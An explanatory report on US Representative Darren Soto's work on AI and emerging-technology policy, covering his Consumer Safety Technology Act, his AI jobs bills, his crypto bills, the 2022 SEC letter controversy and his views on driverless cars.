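# Darren Soto on AI legislation and emerging technology policy

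## Who is Darren Soto, and what say does he have over AI policy?

Darren Soto is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. Since January 2017 he has represented Florida's 9th congressional district, based in Osceola County, south of Orlando. He sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has authority over consumer protection, communications, energy and much technology law, and which handles many of the House's bills on artificial intelligence (AI). His main AI bill, the Consumer Safety Technology Act, would have the federal agency that polices dangerous consumer goods try out AI in its work. MDWiki's *Caucuses of the United States Congress* lists him as a co-chair of the Congressional Blockchain Caucus, a group of members interested in the shared digital ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run.

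Soto is a mid-ranking legislator on AI, but his committee seat lets him amend and vote on AI bills at the stage where most bills stall. He has never chaired the committee or any of its subcommittees, and he did not belong to the House AI Task Force, which studied AI in 2024. His position improved in late 2026, when he narrowly won re-election, his party won the House, and colleagues chose him to lead the Congressional Hispanic Caucus.

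### Career

Soto earned an economics degree from Rutgers University in 2000 and a law degree from George Washington University in 2004, then practised commercial, real estate, family and civil rights law in Florida, according to his office's biography. Early in his legal career, he was class counsel for Hispanic residents in a federal voting rights case against the City of Kissimmee. The residents sought single-member districts for the city commission.

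Soto won a special election to the Florida House of Representatives in April 2007 and served there until 2012, then spent four years in the Florida Senate. His technology work in the Senate focused on manufacturing. In 2015 he got $10 million into the state budget for a microchip and sensor plant at NeoCity, a site in Osceola County. Governor Rick Scott vetoed the money, but the following year Soto steered $15 million to chip manufacturing at the same site.

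In 2016 Soto became the first person of Puerto Rican descent to win a Florida seat in Congress, where he continued to support NeoCity. He voted for the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. In his official biography, his office credits him with helping to bring in three federal grants for NeoCity: $50.8 million under a regional innovation program, $162 million over ten years from the National Science Foundation, and $289 million over ten years from the Defense Department. Such biographies tend to overstate a member's role in securing money, so the grants are better evidence of his interests than of his influence. The biography has no entry on AI.

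Soto spent his first term on the Natural Resources and Agriculture committees and moved to Energy and Commerce in January 2019. He hoped to promote legislation that "pushes for technological advances", in a list that also included better-paid jobs, health care and climate change, according to Florida Politics in *Darren Soto tapped for House Energy and Commerce Committee*. When he returned to the committee four years later, he put "local tech jobs and manufacturing" first among his aims, according to his office's announcement, *Soto Named to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2023). Legisletter's *Darren Soto* lists his committees for 2025 and 2026 as Energy and Commerce and Natural Resources.

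### How a House bill becomes law

Any House member can introduce a bill as its sponsor, and other members can formally add their names in support as cosponsors. The Speaker refers the bill to the committee that covers its subject, so a bill on AI in consumer products goes to Energy and Commerce and one on AI in weapons goes to Armed Services.

The committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, has the most say over what happens next. The chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing, where members question outside witnesses, and whether it gets a markup, where members propose changes to the text and vote on sending it to the full House. Often a subcommittee holds both first. Most bills get neither and go no further.

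A bill that clears committee waits for the majority's leaders to schedule a floor vote. The House usually considers uncontroversial bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Other bills need a simple majority. The Senate must then pass the same text, and 41 senators can generally block a bill there by refusing to end debate. Sometimes a senator introduces a matching "companion bill" so that both chambers can start work at once. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

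According to his office, Soto's own bills have taken most of these paths. His bill against the sale of marlin, sailfish and other billfish passed the House on June 25, 2018, and became law on August 2. His bill to add two backup aircraft to the government's hurricane-monitoring fleet became law in 2017 as an amendment to a larger weather bill. In June 2020, the House passed his bill for a memorial to the victims of the 2016 Pulse nightclub shooting, but it became law only after a second attempt in the next Congress. The Venezuela TPS Act, which would have protected Venezuelans in the United States from deportation, passed the House in 2019 and again in the 2021–22 Congress but never became law. President Biden granted the protection by executive action instead.

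Soto's technology bills are often described as having "passed the House", which means much less than it sounds. A small measure can also have a better chance of becoming law as part of a larger must-pass bill than through a vote of its own. Soto has some skill at this, having tied for the most laws passed by any first-term member in 2017 and 2018.

### What the committee seat allows him to do

A committee member can question witnesses on the record, offer amendments at markup and vote on whether a bill advances. Members can also press the chair to take up their own bills, and can offer their votes on other matters in return. Soto, for example, sponsored the Consumer Safety Technology Act and sat on the committee that considered it. FedScoop's *Consumer product regulators would get AI assist from House bill* reported that the committee approved the bill, and FedScoop's *Consumer Product Safety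 Commission* page records that the House later passed it.

A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members who share an interest, and it cannot hold a markup, amend a bill or send one to the floor. It can invite speakers, write letters and try to get its members to vote the same way. The official register, the Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2025), lists the Air Force Caucus and separate groups for candy, bourbon and compost. Joining a caucus therefore shows something about a member's interests but very little about their power.

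The Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee is the Energy and Commerce panel closest to AI regulation. It handles consumer protection and has held hearings on AI rules. Its 2025 roster lists Soto third among the Democrats, after Jan Schakowsky of Illinois and Kathy Castor of Florida. Members generally speak in that order at hearings, and seniority is a factor, though not a decisive one, when a party chooses chairs. Schakowsky is retiring, which leaves only Castor ahead of Soto on that list.

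Third in the minority is still a modest position. Republicans have held the House since January 2023, so for four years Soto has been able to propose and object but not set the agenda. A minority member's bill moves only if the majority is willing, which favors narrow bills with Republican support over sweeping ones. Democrats ran the House during his first four years on the committee, and in 2021 and 2022 he concentrated on its subcommittees on telecommunications and technology, environment, and consumer protection.

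### The AI Caucus

Soto has led neither of the two House bodies that have had "artificial intelligence" in their names. The older is the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, launched it in May 2017 with Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, as co-chair, according to its archived *Our Mission* page. The two also introduced a bill to set up a federal advisory committee on AI, acting as individual members because a caucus cannot introduce legislation.

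The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus brings in experts from universities, government and business to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI and to help spread its benefits. The caucus's current *Our Mission* page lists four chairs: Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Doris Matsui of California, and Republicans Michael McCaul of Texas and Jay Obernolte of California. Its meetings are mostly briefings. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who succeeded Delaney as co-chair, told GovCIO Media & Research in *AI Caucus Co-Chairs* that about 15 members of Congress came to an average briefing, which he considered a good turnout for a caucus.

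No official source confirms that Soto belongs to the Congressional AI Caucus. His office's biography does not mention it, and the House's official register lists only officers, leaving each caucus to keep its own membership list. He was not an officer in April 2025, when the register showed the same four chairs. Vote Smart's *Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative* names the earlier leaders as co-chairs McNerney and Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio and vice chairs McCaul and Anna Eshoo of California, so Soto was not among them either. Membership would matter little, since it would bring him briefings but no extra vote.

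### The House AI Task Force

The other body had more standing because the party leaders created it. On February 20, 2024, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and appointed twelve members each. Obernolte chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Johnson's office (2024) said the task force would explore how Congress could keep the country ahead in AI while considering what guardrails might be appropriate, and would write a report with guiding principles and policy proposals.

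Soto was not on the Task Force. He does not appear in the membership list from its launch or in the one in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, which Hakeem Jeffries's office published that December. Florida had four members on the Task Force, all Republicans: Neal Dunn, Kat Cammack, Scott Franklin and Laurel Lee. The Democratic members came from eight other states, and four of them were from California.

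Soto's absence from the Task Force is easy to overinterpret. Matsui and McCaul, who now co-chair the AI Caucus, were also absent, and with twelve places per party, most interested members were bound to miss out. But the omission put him at a practical disadvantage, because the 24 members spent most of a year consulting experts and agreeing on recommendations that legislators have since used in writing bills. In May 2026, Ted Lieu introduced a bill on deepfakes (AI-made media that pass as real) and whistleblower protection. According to his office's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026), it draws on the Task Force's report and other members' bipartisan bills.

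Like a caucus, the Task Force could not pass or amend bills. Its proposals have to go through the standing committees. Soto sits on one of these, Energy and Commerce, so he can vote in committee on the proposals sent there, which most of the Task Force's members cannot do.

### The 2026 election and the Hispanic Caucus

Soto nearly lost that vote. In 2026 Florida adopted a new congressional map that stretched his district south into Okeechobee, Glades, Highlands and Indian River counties and split Central Florida's Puerto Rican neighborhoods among several districts. On a standard index of partisan lean, his district went from four points more Democratic than the country to eight points more Republican, the biggest shift of any Florida seat. CBS News, in *Dan Green wins crowded GOP primary in Florida's 9th District*, called the new lines a gerrymander that heavily favored Republicans.

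Soto won between 53.6% and 58% of the vote in his five earlier races for the seat. This time he beat Green by 50.27% to 49.73%, or 1,540 votes out of about 285,000. Florida orders a recount when the gap is half a percentage point or less, and his margin exceeded that by a few hundredths of a point. Updated county totals on November 7 made it clear that there would be no recount, according to *Rep. Soto, Elijah all but guaranteed as winners with final ballots tallied* (Stockbridge, 2026). Osceola and Orange counties, which have large Puerto Rican populations, decided the race for him, according to *That's what saved him* (Delgado, 2026).

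On December 1 the Congressional Hispanic Caucus elected Soto its next chair. He takes over from Adriano Espaillat of New York on January 3, 2027. The caucus will have 55 members, the most in its history, Diario Libre reported in *Congresista por Florida es elegido presidente del Caucus Hispano* (2026), and Soto will be its first chair from Florida, according to VoteWiser's *Rep. Darren Soto, who survived tough reelection race, named next Hispanic Caucus chair* (2026). It has the same formal limits as other caucuses, but in practice it has far more influence than the AI Caucus, because its members are all Democrats who often act together, and party leaders have reason to listen to a chair who speaks for 55 lawmakers.

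His stated priorities for that role are health care and affordable housing, according to Diario Libre. Two weeks after the election, he was calling for relief from the high cost of living and for changes to immigration law and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, as Delgado (2026) reported in *Darren Soto aboga por aliviar el alto costo de vida*. As of early December, no statement had surfaced in which he made AI a priority for the caucus.

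The change of majority probably matters more for his AI work. From January 2027, Democrats will choose the chairs of Energy and Commerce and its subcommittees, who will decide which AI bills get hearings and markups. By early December, no new committee or subcommittee post for Soto had been announced. Bills his party passes will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers, to become law. Any of Soto's own bills that Congress has not finished by January 3 will lapse, and he will have to reintroduce them.

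## What would his AI bills do, and what has become of them?

None of Soto's AI bills has become law. The Consumer Safety Technology Act has come closest, passing the House in 2024 and again in July 2025, but it has not passed the Senate. His two bills on AI and jobs, from 2019 and 2023, would each have ordered a federal report. All three would have federal agencies try out or study AI, without placing any duty on companies that build or sell it.

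### The AI pilot program

The *Consumer Safety Technology Act* has three parts. The first concerns the federal product safety agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which also oversees recalls. The CPSC would have one year from enactment to start a pilot program, in which it would have to use AI for at least one of four purposes:

- tracking trends in injuries involving consumer products
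- identifying hazards in consumer products
- monitoring shops and websites for recalled goods still on sale, whether new or used
- identifying imports that existing safety law bars from the country

The words "at least one" make this a light requirement. The CPSC could comply with a single program that sorts injury reports, without using AI for recalls or imports. Supporters tend to describe the bill as if the agency would do all four tasks.

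The CPSC would also have to consult specialists in AI and data science, cybersecurity experts, retailers, manufacturers, and consumer product safety organizations, and could consult anyone else it thought appropriate. The consultation would have to comply with section 6 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which limits what the agency can disclose about a manufacturer's products.

Within a year of the pilot's end, the CPSC would send a report to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and publish it online. The report would cover the pilot's findings and data, including how much AI had improved the agency's safety work. The bill sets no end date or minimum length for the pilot, so the reporting deadline would never take effect if the pilot never formally ended. If the CPSC took the full year to start and then ran the program for two years, Congress might wait four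 years for the report.

The bill authorizes no new money and creates no new posts, so the CPSC would have to pay for the pilot out of its existing budget. It defines "consumer product", "Secretary" and "token" but not "artificial intelligence", so the agency could count fairly simple statistical software as AI. It sets no accuracy standard and does not require the CPSC to keep using a system that works.

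AI developers, online marketplaces and makers of products that contain AI would have no new obligations. The pilot would treat a talking toy that runs on a chatbot like any other product that might injure someone.

Suppose a company recalls a portable heater because its cord can overheat. The recall notice includes the brand, model number and photographs. Months later, someone lists one of the heaters on an online marketplace as "small heater, works great", with a phone picture and no model number. A keyword search for the model number would miss it. An AI system could compare the listing's picture and wording with every recall notice and score how closely they match.

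A CPSC employee would have to check the high-scoring listings, because the heater might be a safe model from the same product line or a recalled one that its owner has had repaired. If the match was correct, the agency could ask the marketplace to remove the listing. Federal law already prohibits the sale of recalled goods, so the pilot might speed up the search but would not add to the agency's powers. A useful report would compare the listings found with and without AI, the false matches and the staff hours spent, though the bill does not specifically require any of these measures.

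### The blockchain and token reports

The second part would give the Commerce Department a year to study how blockchain could protect consumers, particularly against fraud. The department would look at current and emerging uses, commercial investment, partnerships between government and business, and the benefits and risks. It would have to consult the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, and take public comments. It would then have to report to Congress within six months of completing the study.

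The instructions lean toward promoting the technology. The bill would require Commerce to consider changes to federal rules that could encourage the use of blockchain against fraud, but would not require it to consider new restrictions.

The third part would give the FTC a year to report on unfair or deceptive practices in the sale of digital tokens. The FTC would list its enforcement actions and other efforts, and recommend any legislation it thought necessary. The bill defines a token as a transferable digital representation of information recorded on a blockchain or similar ledger, which is broad enough to cover both bitcoin and a concert ticket. Although this part has the short title "Digital Taxonomy Act", it does not sort tokens into legal categories. It includes a finding that the FTC should give its staff the training and resources to pursue token cases, but the finding is not binding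 and provides no funding.

Published summaries of the bill are not always reliable on these two reports. According to the one-page explainer from the office of Senator John Curtis, the Utah Republican who leads the Senate version, Commerce would study supply chains and product tracing, and would join the FTC in reporting on tokens. The House text does not mention supply chains and assigns the token report to the FTC alone.

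### Through the House, twice

Jerry McNerney, the former AI Caucus co-chair, sponsored an earlier version of the bill, H.R. 3723, in 2021. McNerney left Congress in January 2023, and that July Soto introduced H.R. 4814, which had the same three parts, according to Bloomberg Law's *BGOV Bill Summary* (2024). The House passed it in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, as FedScoop reported, and expired with that Congress.

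Soto's staff soon tried again. The printed draft of the next version, H.R. 1770, is date-stamped December 20, 2024, two weeks before the old Congress ended, and its file name still includes the previous bill's number, 4814.

Soto introduced H.R. 1770 on March 3, 2025, and the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote the next day, according to the action history on Open States. A committee can act that quickly only when the majority has already agreed to a bill. The committee filed its report on June 12, and the House took it up on July 14 under suspension of the rules.

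The House passed H.R. 1770 by 336 votes to 36. Republicans split 161 to 32 and Democrats 175 to 4, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, July 14th, 2025* (2025). The margin was comfortable, but the bill drew more opposition than the other two bills with recorded votes that day, which had ten opponents between them. Nobody spoke against H.R. 1770 on the floor, so the debate does not explain why 32 Republicans opposed it.

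The bill had Republican help throughout. Bob Latta of Ohio managed the debate for the majority and said that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the bill with Soto. In the Congressional Record (2025), Latta argued that AI and blockchain were making private businesses more efficient and that the federal government should get the same benefits.

The House text reached the Senate on July 15. On September 10, Senators John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 2766, which also went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where both sit. In a statement from Curtis's office, Blunt Rochester said she looked forward to "getting it over the finish line".

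The companion, S. 2766, was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Consumer Safety Technology Act*. In August the committee approved bills on children's online safety, children's privacy when using AI, chatbots and AI toys, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Curtis helped write the chatbot amendment, but S. 2766 was not among the bills listed.

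No Senate vote on either version had been reported by early December 2026. With both due to lapse within weeks, the only realistic way to pass either is probably as part of a larger year-end bill. The House, under Republican control, has passed the bill in two successive Congresses, so Soto's problem has been getting Senate time for a small bill.

### Could the CPSC run the pilot?

Soto defends the bill by arguing that enforcement has to keep up with lawbreakers. "The crooks are already using AI," he told the House in July 2025, and "the cops on the beat" needed it too. He added that committee witnesses expected AI to make the CPSC more efficient.

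He did not give an example of the crooks. The comparison fits some of the pilot's four purposes better than others. Someone who relists recalled goods under a vague description, or mislabels a shipment to get it past customs, is evading the authorities, and AI could make that easier. Most product hazards have more ordinary causes, such as a bad design or a faulty part. For those, the efficiency argument is better, because a small agency has more injury reports and online listings than its staff can read.

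Mary Boyle, then a CPSC commissioner, repeated Soto's line with approval in her *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2025). She was "very encouraged" by the proposal, but she wanted the agency to do much more than the bill requires, including building up its technical knowledge of products that contain AI, warning the public about their hazards and helping to set standards for them. She was especially worried that toys and other products that imitate human companionship could manipulate children, a risk the bill does not address.

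Boyle also warned that the agency's resources had become "increasingly constrained", but was confident that its staff could adapt. President Trump dismissed her and the commission's two other Democrats in May 2025, two months before the House voted.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, supported the bill but raised the sharpest doubts about it on the House floor. He said AI could relieve some of the strain on underfunded and understaffed agencies, but called the bill "no replacement for strong, independent, and bipartisan agencies" with proper funding and staff. He urged Republicans to oppose what he described as Trump's attempts to weaken or even dismantle the CPSC and the FTC.

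The staffing concern is serious. AI can save an agency time, but someone has to choose the system, test it and check what it flags. If it flags thousands of listings, it will add work before it saves any. Because the bill provides no money and requires only one use of AI, a depleted CPSC could comply with a token effort. Congress would then learn little from the report on such a small pilot.

Independence matters more for the report than for running a pilot, because the agency would be evaluating its own work. Commissioners do not need job security to oversee software that matches photographs, but those who serve at the president's pleasure may be slower to publish results that embarrass the administration. The bill does not require an outside evaluation.

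The pilot still seems worthwhile, mostly because it would require the agency to publish evidence about a use of AI that could save lives at low cost. The bill would be better with a fixed end date, a modest budget and a list of things to measure.

### Two bills on AI and jobs

Soto introduced the AI JOBS Act on January 28, 2019, in his first month on the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would have required the Labor Department to report on the growth of AI and its effect on American workers. The report would have identified the industries likely to grow most through AI, the groups whose career opportunities might expand, and those most vulnerable to losing their jobs. The department would have worked with schools and universities, employers, think tanks and the Secretary of Commerce.

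Five Democratic and four Republican colleagues joined him, including Ro Khanna of California and Elise Stefanik of New York. Intel, Lyft and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also supported the bill, according to his office's *Rep. Soto Introduces Bipartisan AI Jobs Act of 2019* (2019). The bill did not become law.

He returned to the idea on July 6, 2023, with the Jobs of the Future Act, H.R. 4498. The main change was that the National Science Foundation would write the report jointly with the Labor Department. Four House members cosponsored the bill, including Blunt Rochester and Lori Chavez-DeRemer, an Oregon Republican who became Secretary of Labor in 2025. The New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, included it in its *Artificial Intelligence Bill Endorsements*.

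Despite those endorsements, H.R. 4498 did not get a vote. The last action recorded in LegiScan's *Jobs of the Future Act of 2023* came on the day Soto introduced the bill, when it was referred to the Committee on Education and the Workforce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Soto sits on neither, so he could not push the bill as a committee member, as he did with the Consumer Safety Technology Act.

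No reintroduction of either jobs bill has surfaced in the 2025–26 Congress, but other members have introduced bills on the subject. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 to assess or address AI's effects on the labor market. One of them, the Workforce of the Future Act, would order a similar study and give workers, teachers and students resources to build new skills. *Reps. McIver, Cleaver Reintroduce Bill to Protect and Prepare Workers* (2025), from the Office of Rep. LaMonica McIver, lists Blunt Rochester as a sponsor of the Senate version.

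The 2019 bill looks better now than it probably did at the time. A Labor Department report from around 2020 would have given economists an official baseline from before generative AI reached most offices. But the report would have gone out of date quickly, because both of Soto's bills called for a single report rather than continuing data collection.

### AI bills he has cosponsored

Apart from bills on deepfakes, public records confirm only one significant AI cosponsorship by Soto from 2023 to 2026. The available lists of his cosponsorships are incomplete, so there may be others.

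The confirmed AI bill concerns phone fraud. In 2025 Soto cosponsored the QUIET Act (Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications Act), H.R. 1027. Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, had sponsored a version in the previous Congress. According to the New Democrat Coalition's summary, that version would have required anyone using AI to imitate a human in an automated call or text to disclose it, and would have raised penalties for using AI to impersonate someone in order to defraud or harm.

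The QUIET Act is a small bill, but it would go further than Soto's own AI bills by imposing requirements on private users of AI and punishing some of them for misuse. It is therefore better evidence that he accepts some direct regulation of AI than anything he has written on product safety or jobs.

### Left out of the 2026 packages

In 2026 House members began to combine smaller AI bills into large ones. The first was the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, which Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, the former leaders of the House AI Task Force, introduced on April 27. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals and would carry out many of the task force's recommendations, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). The package covers technical standards, research computing, government use of AI, small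 businesses, fraud, whistleblowers and education.

None of Soto's bills appears in the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). Its table of contents lists no CPSC pilot, blockchain study or token report. The closest match is an "AI Workforce Research Hub", which overlaps in subject with his two jobs bills but reproduces neither. Soto was not among the five sponsors LegiScan listed for the act, which was still in committee in September 2026.

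A second package followed in June, when Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a dozen bills that the draft incorporates, and none is Soto's. This omission is the more surprising one because Trahan helped lead H.R. 1770, and Houchin, its Republican co-leader, supported the draft. The draft would still improve federal data on AI's effects on jobs and forecasts of which occupations it will affect, which is much of what Soto asked for in 2019.

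Soto's proposals may have been left out of both packages for innocent reasons. H.R. 1770 had already passed the House, so adding it to another House bill would have done little to advance it, and its blockchain and token sections would not fit well in a package about AI. The jobs bills had no current version to include. But a place in either package would have given his proposals a second chance at becoming law and tied them to measures that party leaders and large companies care about more than a pilot at the CPSC.

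The American Leadership in AI Act went to seven committees, including Energy and Commerce. If that committee had marked up the bill, Soto could have offered the CPSC pilot as an amendment. He will have the same chance in 2027 if the bill's sponsors reintroduce it.

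## What has he done on digital assets and driverless cars?

Soto has taken bolder positions on digital assets than on AI. His main token bill would have exempted many cryptocurrencies from securities law, and in 2022 he signed a letter challenging federal inquiries into crypto companies. He supports driverless cars and has pressed Congress to write national rules for them. But in February 2026 every Democrat on his subcommittee voted against the Republican bill that would have set such rules.

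### Security, commodity or neither?

A token's legal category decides which federal agency oversees it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees securities, which are investments such as shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and similar contracts based on commodities, which are interchangeable goods such as wheat and gold. Some tokens are neither securities nor commodities, such as one that works only as a concert ticket.

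Courts usually apply the test from *SEC v. Howey*, a 1946 Supreme Court case. An arrangement is an investment contract, a type of security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

A startup might sell tokens to pay for building a file-storage network. The buyers are counting on the startup to make the tokens valuable, so this looks like a sale of securities. Five years later, thousands of unrelated computers run the network and customers spend the tokens on storage. A buyer now depends much less on the startup, and the token looks more like a commodity. The *Howey* test doesn't clearly establish when that change happens.

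If the token is a security, the startup must register the sale with the SEC and publish its finances and risks, or find an exemption. Many exemptions restrict sales to wealthy investors. Platforms that trade the token have to register too. If the token is a commodity, the startup can generally sell it to anyone without those disclosures.

The CFTC can pursue fraud in the spot market, where people buy tokens outright, but it has had no general power to set rules for that market's platforms. In 2022 Christy Goldsmith Romero, then a CFTC commissioner, called the market "largely unregulated" and asked Congress to close the gap, according to MeriTalk.

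Crypto companies have mostly preferred the commodity label. But Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden, wrote in October 2022 that he believed "the vast majority" of nearly 10,000 tokens were securities, according to News From The States' *Despite FTX fallout, some U.S. House members still skeptical about crypto regulation* (2022).

### The Blockchain Caucus

Soto became a co-chair of the Congressional Blockchain Caucus in January 2019, joining Democrat Bill Foster of Illinois and Republicans Tom Emmer of Minnesota and David Schweikert of Arizona. The caucus had 16 members and favored a hands-off approach that would let blockchain develop as the internet had, according to Florida Politics' *Darren Soto to lead Congressional Blockchain Caucus*. Soto said he wanted to "educate and promote blockchain in Congress".

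The same four were still in charge in September 2024, according to the Committee on House Administration's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2024). No official source confirms that Soto has kept the post in the 2025–26 Congress.

The role has made him popular with the industry. The Crypto Council, a trade group, honored him as one of its main supporters in Congress, according to Florida Politics' *Crypto Council names Darren Soto among top supporters of digital currency*. He was the only Florida member it recognized.

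### His digital-asset bills

The most ambitious is the Token Taxonomy Act, which Soto first introduced in 2018 with Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican. It would have excluded qualifying tokens from the federal definition of a security. Broadly, a token would qualify if no single person or group could change the rules that created it and it did not represent a financial stake in a company. The startup's storage token might qualify once the network ran independently, and the startup would then know that securities law did not apply to the token.

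The two reintroduced the bill in March 2021, promising "clarity for businesses, consumers, and regulators", according to *Press Releases* from the Office of Rep. Darren Soto. It never became law. Passing it alone would probably have widened the gap that Goldsmith Romero described, because it would have removed tokens from the SEC's authority without giving the CFTC matching power over the spot market.

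His other bills were more cautious and, like his AI bills, called for studies before rules. In August 2021 he introduced the Virtual Currency Consumer Protection Act and the U.S. Virtual Currency Market and Regulatory Competitiveness Act. The bills would have required the CFTC to report on ways to protect consumers, including from price manipulation, and to keep American regulation competitive, according to the Office of Rep. Darren Soto's *Soto Introduces Bipartisan Bills to Encourage Consumer Protection and Regulatory Competitive Developments* (2021).

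Another 2021 bill, the Blockchain Technology Coordination Act, would have created a Commerce Department office to manage the federal government's non-military use of blockchain, according to The Block's *Rep. Soto prepares suite of crypto and blockchain legislation*. The blockchain and token reports in the Consumer Safety Technology Act also began as separate bills. When the House passed an earlier version of that act in September 2020, his office's *Soto Blockchain Bills Pass the House* (2020) called them the first blockchain bills to pass the chamber.

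Soto's clearest success was a small amendment to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 that created a specialist post to advise the White House on blockchain and cryptocurrencies. He had first added the proposal to an earlier House bill, the America COMPETES Act, along with an amendment requiring the Labor Department to analyze AI's future in the workforce. When the CHIPS Act passed, he announced only the crypto adviser post.

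In 2021 Soto and the other Blockchain Caucus co-chairs wrote to House colleagues about the cryptocurrency tax provisions in the Senate's infrastructure bill. He also backed a bipartisan Senate amendment to change those provisions.

### The 2024 and 2025 bills

Congress has since taken up broader "market structure" bills, which would divide oversight of tokens between the two agencies. The Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21) passed the House in May 2024 but not the Senate. It would have given the CFTC authority over the spot market for tokens on sufficiently decentralized blockchains and left most others with the SEC. The CLARITY Act, which passed the House in July 2025, takes a similar approach.

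The GENIUS Act, which became law the same month, covers stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. It requires issuers to back them fully with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets.

Soto publicly supported FIT21. After the Agriculture Committee approved it, he wrote that it "addresses regulatory gaps and ensures that consumers are protected". In August 2024 he and several colleagues urged Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate, to back the bill. They also wanted changes to SEC accounting guidance on crypto that companies hold for customers, and recognition of crypto's usefulness for sending money to family abroad.

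His roll-call votes on FIT21, the CLARITY Act and the GENIUS Act are unconfirmed. No statement from him has been found on the two 2025 measures, CLARITY and GENIUS, or on digital-asset legislation in 2026.

Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group, gives Soto an A based on 19 statements and 10 votes. The grade suggests he probably hasn't steadily opposed the industry's bills, but it is a crude measure, because the group rates even his thanks to the Justice Department for recovering a bitcoin ransom as "very pro-crypto".

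It gives the same label to his attack on President Trump's own token. Soto called $TRUMP "a blatant corruption scheme that makes a mockery of valid cryptocurrency" and argued that the Constitution's Emoluments Clause, which restricts gifts and payments from foreign governments, already bans foreign investment in it. He objected to a president profiting from a token but defended the rest of the industry.

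### The "Blockchain Eight"

On March 16, 2022, Soto and seven other House members wrote to Gensler about the SEC's requests for information from crypto companies. Emmer led the letter. The other signers were Republicans Davidson, Ted Budd of North Carolina and Byron Donalds of Florida, and Democrats Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York.

They objected that the SEC's Enforcement Division was questioning companies the agency did not regulate, without a publicly known investigation. They thought other parts of the SEC should have gathered this information. They also suggested the requests might violate the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the paperwork federal agencies can demand, and asked the SEC to explain its practice. The American Prospect's *Congressmembers Tried to Stop SEC's Inquiry Into FTX* (2022) pointed out that this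 law does not apply to enforcement investigations. Their legal objection therefore depended on treating the requests as routine surveys.

The letter became a scandal in November, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had funneled customers' money to his own trading firm. A source confirmed to The American Prospect that FTX was among the companies the SEC had contacted. The agency had asked about FTX's handling of customer deposits and a program that paid interest on them. FTX replied that the program involved no lending, and the SEC said it needed nothing more "at this time".

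FTX employees had donated to five of the eight signers. Emmer and Gottheimer each received $11,600, Auchincloss $6,800, and Budd and Torres $2,900 each, according to The Washington Times (2022). A political committee funded by FTX executive Ryan Salame also spent about $517,000 on Budd's Senate race, and a House Republican campaign group tied to Emmer received $2.75 million from FTX sources.

Soto was not among the recipients. He said he had received nothing from FTX, and accounts that say all eight signers received FTX money are wrong about him. The American Prospect also did not list him among the three signers with donations linked to Coinbase, another large exchange. These figures do not rule out money from other crypto donors.

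The criticism went beyond the donations. The American Prospect asked whether the eight had been acting for FTX, and said their pressure might have discouraged the SEC from looking further. It compared them to the Keating Five, senators who pressed regulators in 1987 to drop an investigation of a donor's savings bank, which later failed. But it had no evidence that FTX had requested the letter, or that the letter had changed what the SEC did.

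Soto replied in a series of posts on November 26, calling for a federal investigation of FTX. He said that the letter had not mentioned the company or slowed any investigation, that his office had had no contact with FTX about the letter, and that legal staff on the Financial Services Committee had approved the text. Torres also defended the letter, calling it ordinary congressional oversight.

Soto's reply is convincing about FTX but less convincing about the letter's purpose. In November he said the letter had "sought clarity" about the SEC's power to request documents. When he announced it in March, he had called the agency's process "overburdensome", and Emmer had said he wanted to protect startups from that process. The signers wanted the SEC to request less from crypto companies, and FTX's failure months later showed why a regulator might need more information from them.

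### Driverless cars

Soto's interest in driverless cars is partly local. The company Beep has run autonomous shuttles in Lake Nona, in his district, since 2019. The state transportation department is also involved in SunTrax, a Central Florida test site for autonomous commercial vehicles.

Soto said at a Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee hearing on June 26, 2025, that driverless vehicles could help young people, older people and people with disabilities get around, according to a U.S. House transcript. He said the vehicles could also cover the last few miles of a trip by train or bus.

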